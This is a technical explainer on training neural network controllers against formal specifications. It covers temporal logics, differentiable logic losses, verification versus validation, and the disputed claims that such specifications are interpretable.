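# Training neural networks on formal specifications: what it does for verification and for interpretability

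## What does it mean to train a network on a formal specification?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers usually set the weights by showing the network data, measuring its error and adjusting the weights to reduce that error. In property-driven training, they also write a requirement on the network's behaviour as a logical formula, called a formal specification, and any breach of it adds to the error. The formula has an exact meaning, so any given behaviour either satisfies it or does not. Interest in the method is strongest where a network controls something physical, such as a robot or an aircraft, and where somebody will later want proof that the network is safe. Many advocates also say that people will find the resulting system easier to understand.

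For example, a small network might steer a vehicle across a yard. Several times a second, it receives the vehicle's position, speed and heading, along with the positions of one obstacle and one goal, and returns a steering angle and an acceleration. Roboticists call this mapping from observations to actions a policy. The vehicle must stay more than 2 metres from the obstacle and reach the goal within 20 seconds.

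### Training with and without the formula

An engineer who has recordings of a good driver can train the network to copy them. Write f for the network, θ for its weights, x for an input and y for what the driver did. L measures the gap between the network's output and the driver's action, and training solves

minimise over θ: average of L(f(x), y)

The figure of 2 metres does not appear in this expression. If the driver always kept clear of the obstacle, the network will probably keep clear too in situations like the recorded ones, but a good fit to the data is weak evidence that the network follows any particular rule. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, trained a controller for a small gliding drone on data alone and then checked it against several rules. One rule required the controller to pitch the drone up when it is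 just above its intended path, moving fast and pitching down quickly. The network's typical error on test data was about 3 per cent of its output range, but it broke this rule on every input sampled from the region where the rule applies.

The other ordinary method is reinforcement learning, in which the vehicle tries different actions and receives points according to a reward function that an engineer has written by hand. Suppose the vehicle loses 1 point for each second of driving and 3 more for each second inside the 2-metre zone. A short cut that saves five seconds but spends one second in the zone then scores 2 points more than the safe route, so training will favour it. A larger penalty would fix this case, but for a task with many stages, the designer cannot easily see which trade-offs a given set of point values will reward. Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach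 to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, gave this as a main reason to generate rewards from formulas instead.

Flinkow and colleagues add the formula, φ, to the objective like this:

minimise over θ: average of λ · L(f(x), y) + (1 − λ) · max Lφ(f(x′))

Lφ is the logical loss, a number that falls as the network comes closer to satisfying φ (the next section explains how to compute it). The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between copying the driver and obeying the rule. The data term averages over places the driver went, while the logical term takes the maximum over every input x′ in the region that the formula covers, including places no driver went. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly during training for a network of useful size, so the trainer searches for inputs with a high logical loss and uses the worst one it finds.

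When a requirement covers a whole drive, the trainer simulates the drive and scores the trajectory against the formula. The trainer can use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning or maximise it directly.

### Three ways to write the requirement

**Constraints on inputs and outputs.** Propositional logic joins true-or-false statements with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). First-order logic adds variables and the phrase "for all" (∀). Most static requirements on networks fit one template:

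∀x. P(x) → Q(f(x))

The specification requires that, for every input x, if x meets condition P, then the network's output meets condition Q. For the vehicle, P might be "the obstacle is straight ahead and less than 4 metres away" and Q might be "the steering angle is more than 15 degrees to the left or right".

A widely used real example is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that score five possible advisories for avoiding a mid-air collision, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". In one of its standard properties, P is that the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Q is that "clear of conflict" scores lower than at least one other advisory, which here means that it is never the worst option. Flinkow and colleagues point out that rules for controllers tend to be permissive in this way. When an intruder is dangerously close, for example, the natural rule is "do not advise clear of conflict",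 which leaves the choice among the four turns open.

A constraint of this kind covers a single decision. Whether a 15-degree turn keeps the vehicle out of the 2-metre zone depends on the vehicle's speed and on what the network does next, so the requirement to stay out of the zone has to be written in a temporal logic.

**Linear temporal logic (LTL).** Amir Pnueli proposed LTL for reasoning about programs in 1977. It describes sequences of discrete steps and adds four main operators to propositional logic: "next" (X), "eventually" (F), "always" (G) and "until" (U). The vehicle's requirement becomes

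G ¬near ∧ F goal

or "always not near the obstacle, and eventually at the goal". The operators also nest: G F goal means that the vehicle is at the goal again and again, without end. Each operator has an exact meaning that can differ a little from its English name. "Slow U past" means that the vehicle is slow until it is past the obstacle, and it also requires that the vehicle does get past at some point. The English sentence leaves that unclear.

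LTL has no units of distance or time, so someone has to decide what counts as "near", and "eventually" has no deadline. If a run is endless, no finite recording of it can refute F goal ("eventually reach the goal"), because the vehicle might still arrive. Li and colleagues therefore use a truncated version of LTL that can be evaluated on finite runs.

**Signal temporal logic (STL).** Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004 for real-valued signals such as distance and speed. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain in their survey, its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators carry time windows. With d for the distance to the obstacle and g for the distance to the goal, both in metres, the requirement is now complete:

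G₀₋₂₀ (d > 2) ∧ F₀₋₂₀ (g < 1)

An example of an STL specification is "At every moment from 0 to 20 seconds the obstacle is more than 2 metres away, and at some moment from 0 to 20 seconds the goal is less than 1 metre away." STL also gives each trajectory a signed score, called its robustness, for how much it passes or fails by. This score is used for training in a later section.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train controllers on formulas of this shape in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*. Their formulas combine "always" and "eventually" over fixed time windows, which is enough to specify avoiding obstacles and reaching places on time. The method excludes "until", "or" and nested temporal operators because it has to convert the formula into constraints on the control signal.

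### Verification and validation

Training on a formula pushes a network towards satisfying it but does not guarantee that it will, so the trained network still has to be checked. Liu and colleagues name two ways a policy trained only to score well can fail. Training may settle on a mediocre solution, or the policy may satisfy the formula from the starting points used in training but violate it from others.

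Verification checks whether the network satisfies the specification. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, it means showing compliance with every "shall" statement in the requirements, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Researchers on neural networks mostly use the word more strictly, for a mathematical proof or refutation of the claim that the formula holds for every input in a stated region. Searching for counterexamples, known as falsification, takes less computation. It can show that a network violates the formula, but if it finds no counterexample, the network may still violate the formula somewhere in the region.

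Validation answers NASA's other question, "Was the right end product realized?" Suppose a verifier proves that the vehicle always satisfies the STL formula above. The vehicle may still shoot past the goal at full speed after 12 seconds and hit the fence behind it, because the formula requires only that g drop below 1 metre at some moment. It may also hit a second obstacle, since the formula mentions only one. In either case the proof would be sound, but the owner would still have a valid complaint. Conversely, a vehicle that once passes the obstacle at a distance of 1.9 metres, at walking pace, fails verification but may suit its owner.

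A computer can carry out verification, at least for small networks, but validation needs people who know what they want and can tell whether the formula captures it. They have to consider everything the formula allows, including behaviour they did not have in mind when they wrote it. So the safety case for a formally specified system depends partly on people reading the formula.

### What "interpretable" can mean

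Papers in this area often call specifications, or the controllers trained on them, interpretable. This conflates three claims: that people can read the formula, that they can predict what the trained system will do, and that they can understand the network's internal computation.

Reading the formula is the most modest of these. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) suggests that when researchers in formal logic call a specification interpretable, they seem to mean that most of its numbers have a meaning attached and that it is not too large, though they don't define "large". In the vehicle's formula, 2 is a distance and 20 is a time, whereas a typical weight deep inside a network stands for nothing anyone can name. That difference is real, but it helps a reader only a little. Siu and colleagues quote a formula that a learning algorithm produced in a 2021 paper. In English, either z stays below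 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and the speed v stays at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 and y drops below 10.54 at some moment from 473 to 491. Anyone who knows the symbols can parse this and still not understand what the machine is doing.

Predicting the vehicle's behaviour takes more than understanding the formula. A person who sees the starting position would have to say which side of the obstacle the vehicle will pass, how closely, and when it will arrive. The formula doesn't determine any of these. It allows a pass on the left at 2.1 metres or on the right at 10, and it allows the vehicle to sit still for twelve seconds and then dash. If nobody has verified the network, the vehicle may also do something the formula forbids.

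A person can make a sound prediction from a formula only if a verifier has proved it and the person reads it correctly. They then know that the vehicle will not come within 2 metres of the obstacle during the first 20 seconds. This is useful, and it may be most of what matters for safety. However, it only predicts what will not happen, and it depends on the proof as much as on the notation.

Understanding the internal computation means finding out how the network gets from its inputs to its output, for example which units track the distance to the obstacle and how they combine to start a turn. Even Flinkow and colleagues' tiny drone controller, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, has about 2,500 weights. Their logical loss depends only on the network's output. Training with it changes the weights but doesn't reward an arrangement that a person could follow. Such an arrangement might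 appear as a side effect, but showing that it had would take separate evidence.

Having one of the three abilities does not guarantee having the others. Regular passengers can predict a bus driver quite well without having read the company's rules or knowing any neuroscience. An engineer might find the unit that tracks distance and still guess the route wrongly, because the route also depends on momentum and on hundreds of successive decisions. A quiz on formulas therefore measures only how well people read them. Researchers have to test prediction by comparing people's forecasts with what the trained system does, and test claims about the internal computation by experimenting on the network itself.

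### Where the claim came from

The idea that temporal logic makes learned behaviour interpretable developed in robotics and planning papers from about 2017 to 2021. These papers used "interpretable" in different senses.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, wanted machines to learn tasks by watching demonstrations. The standard technique infers a reward function from the demonstrator's behavior, but critics had objected that people find such functions hard to understand and correct. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead searched for a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula that explained the demonstrations and had few symbols. "Interpretable" here meant that the formula was short and its operators could be put into plain English.

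One of their own test cases shows how far that is from a description of behaviour. A simulated cleaning robot followed the rule that it should keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The search never returned this rule among its best answers. In all twenty runs it returned "always: room clean". They judged this arguably the better account because it is simpler and leads to the same actions. That is reasonable as an account of the robot's aim, but the robot kept running low on battery and every demonstration ended with dirt still on the floor, so the formula was false at every step as a description of what happened.

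Li and colleagues, writing in *Science Robotics*, called a reward function interpretable if people could easily understand what it represents and know how to improve it. They had two robots cook and serve hot dogs, and specified the task in a sentence close to ordinary English, with steps such as turning on the grill, picking up the sausage and placing it on the grill. Their method translated this sentence into a logical formula, then into an automaton (a diagram of task stages and the conditions for moving between them) with 22 nodes and 43 edges, and then into rewards. Using the automaton, the researchers could see at which stage training had stalled and why. For instance, the robot was slow to learn to flip the grill switch because it earned no reward until the switch flipped. They did not verify the learned policy. A separate safety filter corrected its actions, so the safety guarantee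 came from outside the network.

In *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, Camacho and McIlraith (2019) stated as a premise that LTL is more interpretable than automata or other formal languages. They said the wide use of LTL among non-experts in software development supported this "in small measure", and they illustrated it by replacing the symbols with words, as in "Always have-key". They also thought that automata are often too large and complex for a person to understand, which raises doubt about how interpretable a reward derived from an automaton with 43 edges would be.

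By 2020, the word "interpretable" was being applied to the policy. In *Interpretable Policies from Formally-Specified Temporal Properties*, DeCastro, Leung and colleagues used learned models of car drivers whose style depends on a few numerical settings. They fitted STL templates to the models' behaviour so that a test engineer could change a setting and get, for example, a more awkward driver in front. They assumed that people can interpret the templates. Their "interpretability metric" is the STL robustness score, rescaled, so a computer can calculate it without a person's involvement.

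Siu and colleagues objected in 2023 to the habit of calling formal specifications interpretable. They found no test on human readers in any of the 25 papers they examined that claimed interpretability. Liu and colleagues still say that temporal logics have "easily interpretable semantics", a claim about reading formulas. Manganaris and colleagues go further and present formal methods as a possible way to make the neural-network policies themselves interpretable.

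## How does a logical formula become a loss function?

Gradient descent trains a network by computing how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moving all the weights in the direction that lowers it. A formula that is only true or false is no use for this, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change its truth value. A differentiable logic replaces the two truth values with a range of numbers. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes such a logic as a syntax for writing specifications plus an interpretation function that translates each expression into a loss. Researchers have proposed several interpretation functions, and training on the same formula can go quite differently under each.

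### The objective

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, keep the objective of the 2025 framework, a prediction loss L combined with the worst logical loss Lφ over a region of inputs, but put the weight λ on the logical loss alone. They recompute λ during training from the sizes of the two gradients:

λ = 0.5 × (size of the gradient of L) ÷ (size of the gradient of Lφ)

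If the data gradient has size 4 and the logical gradient has size 20, λ is 0.1, and the weighted logical gradient has size 2. The logical loss therefore affects the weights half as strongly as the data loss, whatever its scale. This makes comparisons between logics fairer, since one logic may produce losses in the hundreds and another only between 0 and 1. Scaling has no effect when the logical gradient is zero, which happens in several of the logics below.

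### Choosing the region

Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 framework splits a static requirement, "if P(x) then Q(f(x))", into two parts. P defines the region to search, and the differentiable logic translates only Q into a loss.

For image classifiers, the region is usually a cube around each data point. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the cube's radius ε is 0.1, the cube holds every image whose pixels all lie within 0.1 of the original's. Cubes suit images because every point in the cube is a valid image. They suit controllers less well because a controller's inputs come in different units and its rules often cover situations far from any recorded data.

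Flinkow and colleagues therefore allow boxes (hyper-rectangles) with a separate lower and upper bound for each input. For example, in the ACAS Xu property about a distant, slow intruder, the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The remaining inputs may take any value in their normal range. Engineers can also draw a smaller box around each data point, wider in some directions than in others.

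The bounds of a box are constants, so the limit on one input cannot depend on the value of another. The drone's rules originally broke this restriction because whether the drone is above its sloping path depends on both its horizontal and vertical positions, and no box captures that exactly. The vehicle in the yard has the same problem. Its network receives coordinates and a heading, and "the obstacle is straight ahead and less than 4 metres away" is not a box in those inputs. The engineer could avoid this by giving the network the distance and bearing to the obstacle instead.

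### One training step

Suppose the engineer writes a stricter rule. Whenever the obstacle is 2 to 4 metres away and within 5 degrees of straight ahead, at any speed up to 5 metres per second, the vehicle must brake by at least 3 metres per second squared and steer left by at least 15 degrees.

The trainer takes a batch of recorded driving and computes the prediction loss. It then picks a random point in the box, say an obstacle 3.5 metres away and a speed of 2 metres per second. The network obeys the rule there. The trainer holds the weights fixed and computes how the logical loss changes with each input. If the loss rises with speed and falls with distance, the trainer moves the point to a slightly higher speed and a slightly shorter distance. If a move takes the point outside the box, the trainer moves it to the nearest point inside. This search is usually called projected gradient descent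 (PGD), and the return to the box is the projection.

After some moves, the point might reach 2.2 metres and 5 metres per second, where the network brakes by only 1 and steers by only 14 degrees. The trainer holds this input fixed and computes how the whole objective changes with each weight. It then changes the weights a little to lower the objective, so the network will probably brake harder in that situation. The search starts again for the next batch, because the new weights may have moved the worst point.

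The search can miss the worst point. For the drone, Flinkow and colleagues ran 50 moves from each of 80 random starts. For images, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues ran 20 moves from two starts. Both groups used a variant called AutoPGD because how well plain PGD works depends heavily on its settings.

This two-part procedure is older than either paper. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, describe it as a game between an optimiser that proposes weights and an adversary that looks for counterexamples. They also explain why the region should be enforced by projection and not by a term in the adversary's loss. That term and the term for the rule can differ greatly in size, and the search then works on one and neglects the other.

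### Turning the connectives into arithmetic

Every logic here starts from comparisons. In DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic), the loss of "t ≤ t′" is max(t − t′, 0), the amount by which t′ falls short of t, or 0 if it doesn't. A vehicle that brakes by 1 when the rule requires at least 3 has a loss of 2, and one that steers by 14 degrees when the rule requires at least 15 has a loss of 1. The loss depends on the units, so if the angle were measured in radians, the second loss would be under 0.02 and would barely affect training.

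DL2 adds the two losses for "and", and multiplies them for "or". Losses are never negative, so the sum is 0 only if both losses are 0, while the product is 0 if either is. A table in the 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues swaps the two operations, apparently by mistake. Under that table, a vehicle that only braked would satisfy "brake and steer". The original DL2 paper and the later table by Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues both use the sum for "and".

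Multiplying works less well when there are many alternatives. The ACAS Xu rule has four, one for each turn advisory. If each of the four comparisons fails by 0.1, the product is 0.0001, and its gradient with respect to each comparison is only 0.001.

DL2 has no operation for "not", so it rewrites the formula until each "not" applies to a single comparison, then replaces that comparison with its opposite. For example, "not (brake ≥ 3 and steer ≥ 15)" becomes "brake < 3 or steer < 15".

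**Fuzzy logics**, which go back to the many-valued logics of Jan Łukasiewicz and Kurt Gödel, give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, where 1 is true. Training can then minimise 1 minus the degree of truth. A comparison between two numbers has to be rescaled to fit this range. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) divides the shortfall by the sum of the two numbers and subtracts the result from 1. This makes the vehicle's braking 0.5 true and its steering 0.97 true.

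All four fuzzy logics in the table below can use the minimum as their "and". Each also has an "and" called a t-norm, which is the same as the minimum in Gödel logic and stronger in the other three. The table lists the t-norms because Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues trained with them.

| Logic | Scale | a and b | a or b | not a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | loss, 0 upwards | a + b | a × b | rewrite the formula |
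| Gödel | truth, 0 to 1 | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | truth, 0 to 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 − a |
| Product | truth, 0 to 1 | a × b | a + b − a × b | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Yager | truth, 0 to 1 | max(1 − ((1 − a)^r + (1 − b)^r)^(1/r), 0) | min((a^r + b^r)^(1/r), 1) | 1 − (1 − (1 − a)^r)^(1/r) |
| STL-style | loss, any number | average weighted towards the worse part | built from "and" and "not" | −a |
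| QLL | loss, any number | (1/p) log(exp(pa) + exp(pb)) | −(1/p) log(exp(−pa) + exp(−pb)) | −a |

Yager logic has a parameter r. At r = 1 its "and" is the same as Łukasiewicz's, and as r grows it approaches Gödel's minimum. In the vehicle example, all four logics give the conjunction a value between 0.46 and 0.5, but their gradients differ. In Gödel logic, only braking has a nonzero gradient, because its value is the lower of the two. In product logic, the gradient is 0.97 for braking and 0.5 for steering.

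Łukasiewicz logic also responds to both here, but only because the two degrees of truth add up to more than 1. Below that, its "and" is flat at 0. Fischer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a formula that requires two numbers to equal 1. If both start at 0.2, max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0) has a gradient of zero, so training cannot begin. DL2 translates the same formula as |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, and minimising this raises both numbers from the start. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) compares a broad range of fuzzy operators and reports that many, including some of the best known, are "highly unsuitable" for this kind of learning.

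An "if … then" that remains inside Q causes a separate problem. One fuzzy version scores "if a then c" as 1 − a + ac. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, apply it to the rule that ravens are black. A network with confidence 0.6 in "raven" and 0.5 in "black" can end up at 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black". Training has raised the confidence in "black" as intended, but it has also satisfied the rule partly by lowering the confidence in "raven". When P only sets the search region, training cannot use this shortcut, because the network does not affect whether P holds.

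**STL-style connectives.** Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, designed an "and" for signal temporal logic with learning in mind. It also works for formulas without time. They use scores, where positive means satisfied, so the table above reverses their sign. Let m be the lowest of the scores sᵢ, let dᵢ = (sᵢ − m)/m, and let ν be a positive number that the engineer chooses. The value of the conjunction is

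- m · Σ exp((1 + ν)dᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(νdᵢ) if m is negative,
- Σ sᵢ exp(−νdᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(−νdᵢ) if m is positive,
- 0 if m is 0.

Both sums give the most weight to the lowest score, and as ν grows the result approaches the plain minimum.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues base **Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL)** on operations that machine learning already uses. Prediction losses are commonly added together, so QLL treats addition as one kind of "and", suited to combining independent statements. For statements about the same situation, it uses a softer version of the maximum, known as log-sum-exp. They use this second "and" in training. Its "hardness" p controls how close it comes to the true maximum. For two losses a and b, its gradient with respect to a is exp(pa) ÷ (exp(pa) + exp(pb)). The two gradients are always positive and add up to 1, and the worse part gets the larger share. The same is true of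 "or", except that the better part gets the larger share. If the four ACAS Xu alternatives all fail by 0.1, each receives a gradient of 0.25, compared with 0.001 in DL2.

However, no smooth "or" can break a tie between two equally good alternatives. The vehicle's original rule required steering at least 15 degrees to the left or to the right. A network that steers straight ahead is equally far from both, so the gradients toward each side cancel in both DL2 and QLL. Training toward either side starts only once something else, such as the data, has moved the steering slightly off centre.

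### The vehicle's two shortfalls

At the point the search found, the two parts of the vehicle's rule have losses of 2 (braking) and 1 (steering). Suppose that after some training, the vehicle brakes by 3.5 and steers by 15.5 degrees at the same point, meeting both parts with 0.5 to spare. The STL-style logic and QLL do not cut their comparisons off at 0, so they give each part a loss of −0.5.

| "And" | Losses 2 and 1 | Gradient | Both met by 0.5 | Gradient |
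|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | not defined at a tie |
| DL2 | 3 | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| STL-style, ν = 3 | 1.86 | (0.96, −0.07) | −0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| QLL, p = 1 | 2.31 | (0.73, 0.27) | 0.19 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| QLL, p = 5 | 2.00 | (0.99, 0.01) | −0.36 | (0.5, 0.5) |

With the maximum, the steering gets no gradient until the braking violation has fallen to the size of the steering violation. DL2 gives both parts equal gradients, although the braking violation is twice as large. QLL at p = 1 gives about three quarters of the gradient to the braking.

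The STL-style row contains a negative gradient. If the steering improves from 1 degree short to 0.9 degrees short, the loss of the whole conjunction rises slightly, from 1.856 to 1.864. Varnai and Dimarogonas used this setting, ν = 3, in their own simulations. They knew of this behaviour and proved that any "and" with all the properties they wanted must show it for some inputs.

Once the vehicle meets the rule, DL2's loss and its gradient are both 0. This is harmless for the weight update, which has nothing to correct at that point, but a search that starts there and uses this loss has no gradient to follow towards a place where the rule fails. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues suggest this as one reason why DL2 trains less well than the logics with negative losses. However, in their written objective the search maximises the loss of the formula itself, while in the original DL2 algorithm it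 minimises the loss of the negated formula, "brake < 3 or steer < 15". Where the vehicle has 0.5 to spare on each part, that loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its gradient is not 0. The weakness therefore comes partly from how the search uses DL2.

QLL has a different problem, which is that its loss can have the wrong sign. At p = 1 it gives the satisfied rule a loss of +0.19, which indicates a violation. This happens because the log-sum-exp of n equal numbers exceeds their maximum by (log n)/p. For two numbers, the gap is 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 5. With "and", the soft loss is never lower than the true maximum, so it can indicate a violation when the rule holds. It can miss a violation with "or", because there it is never higher than the true minimum. If both alternatives fail by 0.1, for example, QLL at p = 1 gives −0.59, which indicates that the rule holds by a wide margin. Raising p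 shrinks the gap, but it also brings the gradient closer to that of the maximum, as the last row of the table shows.

### Why no "and" has every desirable property

An engineer might reasonably want "and" to have three properties. It should be idempotent, so that "A and A" has the same value as A. It should be associative, so that "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)". It should also be shadow-lifting, so that improving one part improves the whole even if the other parts stay the same.

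No "and" operation can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting at once. Varnai and Dimarogonas explain why in a short remark that later papers call a no-go theorem. Suppose three requirements have scores of 1, 1 and 1.1, where higher is better. If "and" is associative, we can combine the two equal scores first, and if it is idempotent, they merge into a single 1, leaving 1 and 1.1. If the second requirement then improves to 1.1, the scores are 1, 1.1 and 1.1, and merging the equal scores again leaves 1 and 1.1. The value of the conjunction is unchanged even though one of its parts has improved, so "and" is not shadow-lifting.

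Their formal definition of shadow-lifting is weaker than the phrase suggests, because it requires a positive gradient only at points where all the parts have the same non-zero value. Their own "and" therefore qualifies despite the −0.07 in the table. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues prove the stronger property for QLL, with positive gradients at all finite values.

Each logic gives up something different:

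- Gödel logic is idempotent and associative, and gives up shadow-lifting.
- Łukasiewicz and Yager logics keep only associativity.
- Product logic and DL2 give up idempotence. In DL2, a part with a loss of 2 counts as 4 if the engineer writes it twice.
- The STL-style "and" gives up associativity, so the value can depend on how the engineer groups the parts.
- QLL gives up idempotence, but only by the gap of (log 2)/p.

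Idempotence seems the least harmful of the three properties to lose, because an engineer can find and delete repeated clauses, while a formula whose parts receive no gradient is hard to repair. Associativity matters more to people who want to reason about formulas, because they expect to regroup clauses freely. Affeldt and colleagues argue that, without associativity, the STL-style logic is unlikely to have a standard proof system.

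Varnai and Dimarogonas prove a second limit. An "and" can be idempotent and have a sign that always shows correctly whether the conjunction holds only if it has a kink where both parts score 0. For the sign to be reliable, the conjunction must score 0 whenever one part scores 0 and the other is positive. Raising either score alone from 0 therefore changes nothing. If the operation were smooth at that point, raising both scores by a tiny amount would raise the conjunction's score by much less than that amount, but idempotence requires it to rise by the same amount. QLL is smooth everywhere, and its sign is unreliable for finite p.

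A reliable sign can make some ways of writing a rule unusable. For example, the rule that a classifier must prefer the correct label can be written as "the correct label scores at least as high as every label". This includes comparing the correct label with itself, which always gives exactly 0. In the STL-style logic, that comparison keeps the whole conjunction at 0 whenever the other comparisons are satisfied, so Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues could not use this form of the rule with that logic.

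### When does a low loss mean that the formula holds?

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from logic. A loss is sound if a low value guarantees that the network satisfies the specification, and complete if every network that satisfies the specification gets a low value. The paper calls a loss with both properties adequate.

Soundness can fail in Łukasiewicz logic. Its "or" is min(a + b, 1), so a disjunction of two half-true statements is completely true. DL2 avoids this problem, since Fischer and colleagues prove that its loss is 0 if and only if the formula is satisfied.

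Capucci and colleagues think this theorem is of little use because in practice the loss is never exactly 0. That is too strong for a single input, because DL2 cuts its comparisons off at 0, so a vehicle with 0.5 to spare has a loss of exactly 0. The objection is stronger for the average over many inputs and for formulas that require exact equality. Small positive losses also have no defined meaning under the theorem. A DL2 loss of 0.01 might come from one comparison that fails by 0.01, or from a four-way "or" whose alternatives each fail by 0.32.

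Their own answer is to treat satisfaction as a matter of degree. They note that two networks can behave almost identically and still get opposite verdicts if one lies just inside a threshold and the other just outside. For formulas without quantifiers, they prove that exp(−loss) equals the degree to which the network satisfies the formula in QLL. This correspondence is exact at every value of the loss, unlike the one in DL2's theorem. However, it applies to graded satisfaction, and someone checking whether the vehicle ever brakes too little still needs a yes or no answer.

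For ordinary yes-or-no truth, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues prove soundness only at infinite hardness, where the soft "and" has become the maximum, but training uses finite hardness. They acknowledge that their work is limited by the lack of a proven bound between the trained loss and the hard formula. Such a bound would be valuable because computing a loss takes much less compute than running a verifier.

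Even a perfect translation of the formula doesn't guarantee that the search will find violations, because all these theorems concern the value of the loss at given inputs. If PGD misses the worst point, the training loss can be 0 while the network still breaks the rule somewhere in the box.

### Proofs checked by computer

It is easy to make small mistakes in these definitions, as the reversed DL2 table suggests. One group has therefore formalised the logics in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The first version, *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024), first had to define partial derivatives, because the library it relied on had no theory of them. Each partial derivative is the change in the function when one coordinate of a vector changes by h, divided by h, in the limit as h goes to 0. The paper then defines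 shadow-lifting as the requirement that every such derivative be positive when all the parts have the same positive value.

Affeldt and colleagues extended this work in 2026, using the same proof assistant, now called Rocq. They express all the logics above except QLL in one common syntax. To prove that the STL-style "and" is shadow-lifting, they needed L'Hôpital's rule, a theorem about ratios whose numerator and denominator both go to 0, and they added a general version to the library.

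The work exposed errors in earlier pen-and-paper proofs. In earlier work, the team had taken it as obvious that their fuzzy comparisons stayed between 0 and 1, which was wrong. They also found that the original proof of shadow-lifting by Varnai and Dimarogonas left out some cases and did not mention L'Hôpital's rule, although the property does hold. The team showed only on paper, without a computer check, that certain logics are not shadow-lifting, and they studied the property only for "and".

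They conclude that product logic and DL2 are the most promising of the logics they cover for combining useful gradients, orderly algebra and a proof system. QLL has since become another candidate, and Capucci and colleagues credit Janis Bailitis with a machine-checked version of it. Proofs of this kind make the translation from formula to loss trustworthy, but they don't show how well a particular network has learned the rule.

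### Semantic loss and constraint layers

All the logics so far compute a formula's value from the values of its parts. Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead uses the probability that the whole formula is true. It treats the network's outputs as independent probabilities, adds up the probability of every combination of true and false values that satisfies the formula, and takes the negative logarithm of the total.

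Semantic loss suits one of the tasks in Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, in which a network predicts which faces of a die are visible in a photograph. A photograph that shows three faces always shows exactly one of each opposite pair. If the network gives 0.8 to one face and 0.3 to the face opposite, the probability of exactly one is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the semantic loss is about 0.48. Repeating or regrouping clauses doesn't change the loss, because the same combinations still satisfy the formula, so semantic loss avoids the trade-off between idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting.

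The number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no output. Six faces give 64, but 30 outputs give more than a billion. Fischer and colleagues note that the method becomes intractable for large constraints with many variables. It also applies only to output probabilities, so it cannot express numeric constraints such as "brake by at least 3".

Constraint layers build the rule into the network. A final layer adjusts the output so that it satisfies the constraint on every input, which removes the need to search for violations. For the vehicle, such a layer could raise the braking to 3 whenever the obstacle is close and the rest of the network outputs a lower value. In their 2025 paper, Flinkow and colleagues list several designs. Early ones handle simpler constraints, and the more recent Disjunctive Refinement Layer can handle allowed regions in separate pieces, such as "at least 15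 degrees to the left or to the right".

A layer that corrects one output at a time does not enforce every requirement. Adversarial robustness, for example, compares the outputs for two nearby inputs, so the layer would need access to both. Adding the layer also changes the network's architecture, whereas a logical loss works with any network that gradient descent can train. An engineer could combine the two approaches by enforcing the simplest rules with a layer and training for the rest with a loss.

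## How are requirements about time turned into a training signal?

The vehicle may make hundreds of steering decisions in 20 seconds, and the requirement to avoid the obstacle and reach the goal in time applies to all of them together. Engineers therefore need a score for the whole trajectory and a way to find which decisions to change to raise it. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides the score. If they have a differentiable model of the vehicle, they can use the chain rule to calculate how changing each decision would affect the score. Otherwise, they use reinforcement learning with a reward derived from the STL formula.

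### STL robustness

Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler proposed the standard version of this signed score, STL robustness, in 2010. A positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the formula. (Adversarial robustness is something else, a property of a network whose inputs change slightly.) Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2023), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the rules, which build the score of a formula from the scores of its parts:

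- A comparison scores its margin. In the vehicle's formula, "d > 2" scores d − 2 and "g < 1" scores 1 − g.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest score in its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- For "A until B", take each moment in the window in turn. Find B's score at that moment and A's lowest score from the start up to and including that moment, and keep the lower of the two. The highest value kept is the score.

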